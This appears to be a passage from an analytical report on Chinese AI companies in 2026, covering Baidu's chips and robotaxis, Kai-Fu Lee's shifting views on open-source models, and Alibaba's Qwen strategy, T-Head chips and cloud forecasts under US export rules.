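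Demand seems real. According to an article in the promotional section of Caixin, Baidu said on its 16 November call that its three largest customers for rented AI chips, by contract value, had all renewed for several years, one of them for six times as long as before. Li told investors that the cloud equipment was paying for itself faster. Baidu reported only a combined figure for rented chips, Kunlun and model services, which made up over half of AI cloud infrastructure revenue, according to Eastmoney's *百度Q3电话会* (2026), so investors can't tell how much Kunlun earns. Washington made its rule on data centres abroad public the same day as the call, so Baidu's optimistic statements may not reflect it.

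Li said at the Baidu World conference on 12 November that customers used to want computing power mainly for training but now want it equally for inference. He expects this to drive demand for chips in the long run. Baidu plans to sell a 1,024-chip supernode commercially in 2027. It has also used an AI system to rewrite the code that runs Ernie 5.5 Flash on an existing Kunlun chip, the P800. Baidu says that in one test the best version produced text about 6.2 times as fast as the original. This fits Liang's prediction that AI would soon solve the software problem of Chinese chips.

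### Baidu's main export is a taxi service

Baidu's largest push abroad is Apollo Go, its robotaxi service. It began fully driverless commercial rides in Dubai in July 2026 and doubled its fleet there in the third quarter. It is also testing on open roads in Switzerland and, with Uber and Lyft, in London. Li told analysts that experience in Hong Kong, where people also drive on the left, had helped Baidu enter London.

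Li argues that the same cars should earn more in richer cities abroad, where fares are higher. Apollo Go already covers its cost per vehicle in Wuhan, even though rides there are very cheap. He also believes the market outside China and the United States is bigger than China's. When an analyst asked in May how revenue was split between China and other countries, Li gave no figures but said the domestic operation was still far larger.

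Driverless taxis are also a less dependable business than software. Apollo Go gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026 but only about a million in the second, because it had to adjust its operations in some Chinese cities for regulatory reasons. Each foreign city has its own regulator. Baidu's other exports are smaller and include software that creates artificial presenters for online shopping broadcasts in 24 languages.

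### 01.AI gives up its own large models

Lee's company, 01.AI, published Yi-34B openly in November 2023 but offered its later and stronger models, Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, only through an API. In January 2025 Lee announced that 01.AI would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones that could make money, according to TechNode.

01.AI, with 200 employees, then decided to adapt DeepSeek's models for companies in finance, gaming and law. Chinese chief executives had begun asking for the models in late January, and Lee said it became imperative to embrace them "as our primary bet", The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reported in March. Lee expected revenue of 100 million yuan ($13 million) in the first quarter of 2025, as much as in all of 2024, though the company was not yet profitable.

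He said that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could still justify the cost of training large models. He expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive as model developers in China, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States. In November 2025 he said start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax faced an "uphill struggle".

The Chinese half of the forecast has held up well for consumer apps, where Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek were the top three in September 2026. It looks much weaker among developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed with Anthropic's best public model in July, and Zhipu's GLM models accounted for more than 60% of token use among open-weight models in Databricks data cited by Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Zhipu has the mass audience that Lee thought essential.

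### Why Lee expected open models to win

At a Beijing forum in March 2025, Lee said that the closed route was "unsustainable" and that open source was "the only viable path forward", according to *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek* (Amanda Liang and Levi Li, 2025). He argued first from costs. OpenAI had reportedly spent $7 billion on operations in 2024, and Lee put DeepSeek's costs at about 2% of that, or $140 million. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had far more users, whose requests cost money to answer. Lee also called DeepSeek "infinitely lasting" because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for everything, but a year later Liang was raising money from outside investors.

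"The biggest nightmare for Sam Altman is that his competitor is free," Lee said of OpenAI's chief executive, adding that he had met many people who had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. But a company can offer a free chatbot without releasing the model's weights. Baidu made Ernie Bot free three months before it published any of Ernie 4.5's weights. Open weights matter more to businesses with confidential data to protect.

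His third reason was that companies learn from each other's releases. In a November 2025 Bloomberg interview, available in an unofficial transcript, mvark's *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, Lee compared American laboratories to a genius hoping to win a Nobel Prize alone, and Chinese ones to "a study group of smart kids". This explains well how a group catches up but gives less reason to expect it to take the lead, and Lee himself thought a world-changing breakthrough in China was unlikely.

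The interviewer asked whether openness was why so many Chinese AI start-ups made no money, and who would pay for new models. Lee replied that profits would come in China, but later than in America. In the meantime, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would subsidise AI because their shopping, social media and search businesses needed it. He said they spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did and none was reporting huge losses. But Baidu reported a quarterly loss of 11.2 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) that same month, after writing down outdated computing equipment. Lee also didn't explain why large companies should publish the models they build.

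01.AI deploys whichever open model is best, DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, and charges businesses for the work. "We never have to pay DeepSeek or Alibaba," Lee said. He compared 01.AI's position to Nvidia's, since neither company needs a particular developer to win. But 01.AI does need others to keep publishing good open models, so Lee has a strong interest in predicting that they will.

### Lee's more cautious view in 2026

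By 2026 Lee no longer described open source as the only path. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, an interview from that year, he expected one or two dominant closed platforms to exist beside a large open ecosystem, like the iPhone beside Android. He expected the open approach to reach more people but conceded that it "may be less profitable". In 2025 he had called DeepSeek the kernel of a new Windows. In 2026 he used Windows to explain how the American companies might win. Business customers would build on their products, and the revenue would pay for better models.

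His estimate of the American lead had also grown. In November 2025 he put it at three to six months and said it had not changed for a year and a half. In the Capgemini interview he put it at six to nine months, without commenting on the change. He thought Chinese models were 90% to 95% as capable as American ones, with less than a tenth of the training spending.

Lee called the US controls a "double-edged sword" and said it was too early to judge them. He said Chinese companies know they can't spend $50 billion on training a model, so they work on efficiency with the chips they have, including Chinese ones, which are harder to scale. He also explained their openness more plainly than in 2025, saying they share because they cannot win with closed models.

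Lee hopes that low prices and local control over the models will attract customers abroad. Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, which matters in India and other emerging markets. He advises almost every government outside China and the United States to take a leading open model and continue training it on the country's own language, laws and values. This would cost a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million to build a model from scratch.

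This is close to what 01.AI sells, and it has found at least one foreign customer for such work, the mining company in Perth. The advice is sensible for a country that could never afford its own frontier model. But the country would have to repeat part of the work whenever a better base model came out, and it would depend on a foreign developer being willing to publish one. Any developer can stop releasing open models at any time, as Baidu did between Ernie 4.5 and 5.5, even though Lee calls open source "unstoppable".

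## Alibaba: open Qwen models, its own chips and a worldwide cloud

Alibaba's executives defend free models by saying they are meant to bring business to its cloud. In 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs both the group and its cloud arm, combined open models, Chinese chips and foreign data centres in a single plan. By the end of 2026 Alibaba was keeping its leading models closed, and Wu had lowered his growth forecast because of US chip rules.

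### Wu's plan of September 2025

Wu presented the plan on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in English. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system, linking people, software and computing power, and that almost anyone would be able to make software by describing it in ordinary language. Alibaba had therefore chosen to open Qwen so that it could become the "Android" of the AI era. He expected open models to create far more value and reach far more uses than closed ones.

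He also predicted that the cloud would become the next computer. Running these models for everybody would take millions of processors, and he thought perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world could supply them. Alibaba meant to be one of those platforms and was already spending 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years. Wu promised to spend more, and expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

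The comparison with Android is weakest on revenue. Google gives Android away, but phone makers that want its app store have generally had to install other Google services too, and Google earns money from those. Qwen doesn't require companies to use other Alibaba services, so they can download it, run it on Amazon's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing.

### How a free model can sell cloud computing

At a summit in Dubai in February 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, explained how the company makes money from open models. According to Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he contrasted firms that only make models, which struggle to earn money from open ones, with full-stack companies such as Alibaba and Google. He said Alibaba earns money because people are "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure".

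Suppose a retailer wants an AI assistant for its customers. One of its engineers downloads a small Qwen model and tries it for free. To adapt the model to the retailer's documents, the engineer needs powerful chips for a few days and can rent them from Alibaba. Once the assistant goes live, it needs storage, databases and round-the-clock computing power, and the bill grows with every user. If the small model proves too weak, the retailer can pay for a stronger closed one through Model Studio, Alibaba's API platform.

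The retailer could go to another cloud at any of these steps. To win its business, Alibaba has to run Qwen more cheaply or reliably than others, or already be the retailer's supplier. That is easier in China, where Alibaba has the largest cloud, than in countries where most companies already rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Alibaba's income only partly supports Tsai's account. In April 2026 the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that most of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from renting out graphics processors, while selling access to models brought in little, at low margins. Customers who rent processors can run any model, and some are AI laboratories with their own models. Those laboratories would need computing power even if Qwen were closed, so the rental income doesn't show how much business the free models attract.

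The free models are also part of a very expensive operation. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's cloud and chip segment made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, according to Sean's *Alibaba Cloud* (2026). ifeng reported that the separate segment containing the model laboratory and the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because of the cost of answering the app's users. For now, Alibaba needs its shopping business to pay for its models, much as Kai-Fu Lee described.

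### Lin Junyang's departure and the closed Max models

Alibaba was already keeping its largest models closed when Wu gave his speech. That same day, it launched Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. Geopolitechs calls the model open-source, but Alibaba offered it only through its API and chat service. Alibaba had also kept the previous Max model, Qwen2.5-Max, closed. Tsai's remark in Dubai that "our Qwen model is open source" was therefore true of most Qwen models but not of the strongest one.

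Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a leading advocate of open release, announced in early March 2026 that he was leaving. The head of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, left shortly afterwards. Wu told employees by email that Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy and spend more on AI research, according to China Daily's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*. The company denied a "collective resignation" and said it had never judged the model team by commercial measures such as daily users.

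The Financial Times' sources, however, said senior managers had pressed Lin about the resources going into open models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that were better at coding. One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team cared too much about benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Tsai had said almost the opposite in Dubai two months earlier. The same source expected Lin's successor, Zhou Jingren, to align model development with the cloud business's revenue goals.

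The company's denial and this account can both be true, because managers can question a team's budget without setting it a target for daily users. Alibaba declined to comment to the newspaper, whose anonymous sources may have taken sides in the dispute. But Alibaba's releases support their account. It released several closed models in April and kept its leading models for paying cloud customers.

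Alibaba has kept Wu's promise in a narrower sense. The Financial Times' source said Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas, and that it had made Happy Horse, an open video model that had appeared anonymously that week. Little has changed for its largest language models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Wu praised its coding and agent skills in his prepared remarks to investors but did not announce a release of its weights, so Alibaba seems to be keeping this model closed too.

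Alibaba therefore uses open release differently from DeepSeek, which publishes the same model it sells. Alibaba's open models can win over developers, but a customer who wants the best Qwen model has to pay Alibaba for it. Charging for the best model solves much of the problem with the Android comparison, but it also makes Qwen less like Android.

### What three billion downloads show

In August 2026 Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads of its open models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes them all to the previous six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's 227 million, according to Hugging Face. Alibaba had claimed 600 million in September 2025 and over a billion by February, so 3 billion could also be a running total. In that case Qwen would have added about 2 billion in those six months,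 still far more than Google's or Meta's total.

A download shows that a person or program fetched a file. Automated systems often fetch the same model again when they start a new server or run a test, so there are far more downloads than users. Download counts also miss a lot of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Small models are downloaded the most because they run on ordinary computers, but each copy may get very little use.

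Alibaba also counts more than 300,000 derivatives, which are versions of Qwen that other people have changed. These are better evidence that developers are building on Qwen, although many are only compressed or converted copies. Rankings based on actual use can differ. For example, Zhipu's models led in the Databricks data mentioned earlier.

Alibaba earns nothing from a download itself. Apple's choice of Qwen for the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, is a better commercial sign. Wu said that version would launch in December. Rai quotes Hugging Face's report, which described Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt. Wu wanted this influence from an Android of AI, but Alibaba still has to turn it into cloud sales.

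### T-Head's chips and the November 2026 call

T-Head's chips have become central to that effort. Geopolitechs cites reports that Alibaba began using its own chips to train smaller models in early 2025. By spring 2026, T-Head had shipped 470,000 chips and was earning about 10 billion yuan a year, over 60% of it from outside customers, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. Those customers may include companies that rent the chips through Alibaba's cloud.

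On the 19 November call, Wu said Alibaba has been renting out supernodes built on its Zhenwu M890 chip since August and now does so at commercial scale. The next chip, the V900, should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027 with three times the M890's computing performance. Wu expects clusters of V900 supernodes to be in large-scale commercial use in the second quarter. A Chinese transcript of his remarks puts the following chip, the J900, in 2028, but uses a verb that means roughly "push forward", so it is unclear whether Alibaba will launch the J900 that year or already be mass-producing it.

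Wu also said that Qwen was training its next generation of models on T-Head chips. ifeng called this a landmark because Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and used Chinese ones for inference. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) adds that Model Studio already runs inference on Chinese-made chips. Wu didn't say how large the new model was or how much of the training was on T-Head chips. According to Yicai Global, he expected the chips to "fully support ultra-large-scale model training" by the first quarter of 2027. That suggests they can't yet, and that Alibaba is using them to train either a smaller model or only part of a large one.

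His forecasts for the cloud were more cautious.

| Measure | Before the call | On 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud growth in the financial year from April 2027 | 50% | 30–45% |
| Data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 | More than 20 gigawatts | May be lower |
| Cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030 | $100 billion | Unchanged |
| Cloud profit margin in 2030 | Above 20% | Unchanged |

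Yicai Global writes that the growth target "remains" 30% to 45%, but ifeng reports a cut from 50%. ifeng is probably right, because the first analyst asked whether Wu was still confident of growth above 50%. Alibaba's American shares rose more than 3% before the market opened but ended the day down 1.26%.

Wu had announced the 20-gigawatt target, which measures the data centres' size by their electrical power, at Apsara in September 2026. Two months later, he said Alibaba might lower it because of large changes in computing policy in different parts of the world, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026). Capital spending might also fall somewhat, though Alibaba would invest more aggressively in Chinese computing power.

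Reports also differ on when spending will peak. Yicai Global reports Wu as saying that the heaviest period of investment is passing, while 钛媒体 reports that he expects it in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The second version fits better with his forecast that Alibaba's cash flow will turn positive only in the second half of 2028. Alibaba had already spent about 244 billion yuan in six quarters, or 64% of the original 380 billion.

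### Faster chips and slower growth

Wu told investors that Alibaba was making faster progress with Chinese computing power than its managers had expected, but that growth would slow. The company still has too few Chinese chips to replace the foreign computing power it had counted on.

Suppose Alibaba has 100 units of computing power and wants 50 more next year, 30 from foreign chips and 20 from T-Head. New rules cut the foreign supply to 10, while T-Head delivers 25. Alibaba's computing power then grows by 35% instead of 50%, even though T-Head beat its target by a quarter.

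The US rule took effect on the day of the call, but V900 clusters won't reach commercial scale until the second quarter of 2027, and production will take longer to build up. Wu said computing power would remain especially scarce in China for about two years, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里CEO：AI算力依然供不应求，预计在2028年有所好转* (2026). He expected cloud growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, as T-Head's output rises.

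Weak demand does not seem to be the reason for the slowdown. Cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64% in the third quarter, the tenth straight quarter of accelerating growth. Sean also blames the chip supply, because the US rules restrict foreign chips and Alibaba's own won't arrive in volume until 2027.

Wu expects T-Head to supply the great majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. T-Head's best chips will go first to training Alibaba's own models and to a few close partners. For inference, Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips, including some from other Chinese makers. So even if its chip business succeeds, Alibaba will still depend on suppliers such as Huawei that have shortages of their own.

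The 2030 revenue target leaves little room for delay. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, which Wu said was 49% of recurring cloud revenue from outside customers. That recurring revenue was therefore about 36.6 billion yuan a quarter, or $22 billion a year. To reach $100 billion in 2030, it must grow by an average of about 48% a year. If it grows by only 30% over the next year, it will need to grow by about 54% a year after that. Wu's target is therefore compatible with his new forecast only if T-Head delivers in 2028 roughly what he has promised.

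### Alibaba Cloud abroad

In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud had data centres in 29 regions. At Apsara it announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more capacity in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai. In July Selina Yuan, head of its international business, had marked the company's ten years in Singapore by opening a centre there to help 5,000 companies and 100,000 developers use AI. Alibaba had also just opened its third data centre in Malaysia. Rai reports that it now sells Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa.

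The new US rule names several countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, which are part of this expansion. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba told investors the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad. Alibaba could install T-Head chips in its foreign data centres instead, but these are in short supply, and Wu has promised them first to Qwen and to close partners.

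Two days before the call, Caixin reported that Alibaba Cloud would build data centres around the world over the next year, with a focus on Hong Kong. The US applies its China chip controls to Hong Kong too, so building there doesn't make it easier for Alibaba to get Nvidia chips.

Alibaba reports a single revenue figure for its cloud segment, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from abroad. Jacob Cooke of the Beijing consultancy WPIC told Chan that Alibaba's AI revenue came largely from China, where many businesses had yet to buy. Foreign sales of private clouds, which a provider builds for one customer such as a government, also seem small across the industry. In November 2026 Yicai quoted a Chinese cloud executive who said international customers accounted for perhaps under 5% of the private cloud business but took up nearly half of the department's resources.

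Trust is another obstacle. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military access to customer data and helped it with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba called them completely false. But Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so foreign customers have to consider what Alibaba might be ordered to do in future as well as what it has done.

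Foreign customers who are wary of Alibaba's cloud can still run Qwen's open weights on their own machines, which makes Qwen easier to accept abroad than the cloud. But the most cautious customers, who have the strongest reason to choose the free model, are also the least likely to rent computing power from Alibaba, and that rental income funds Qwen.
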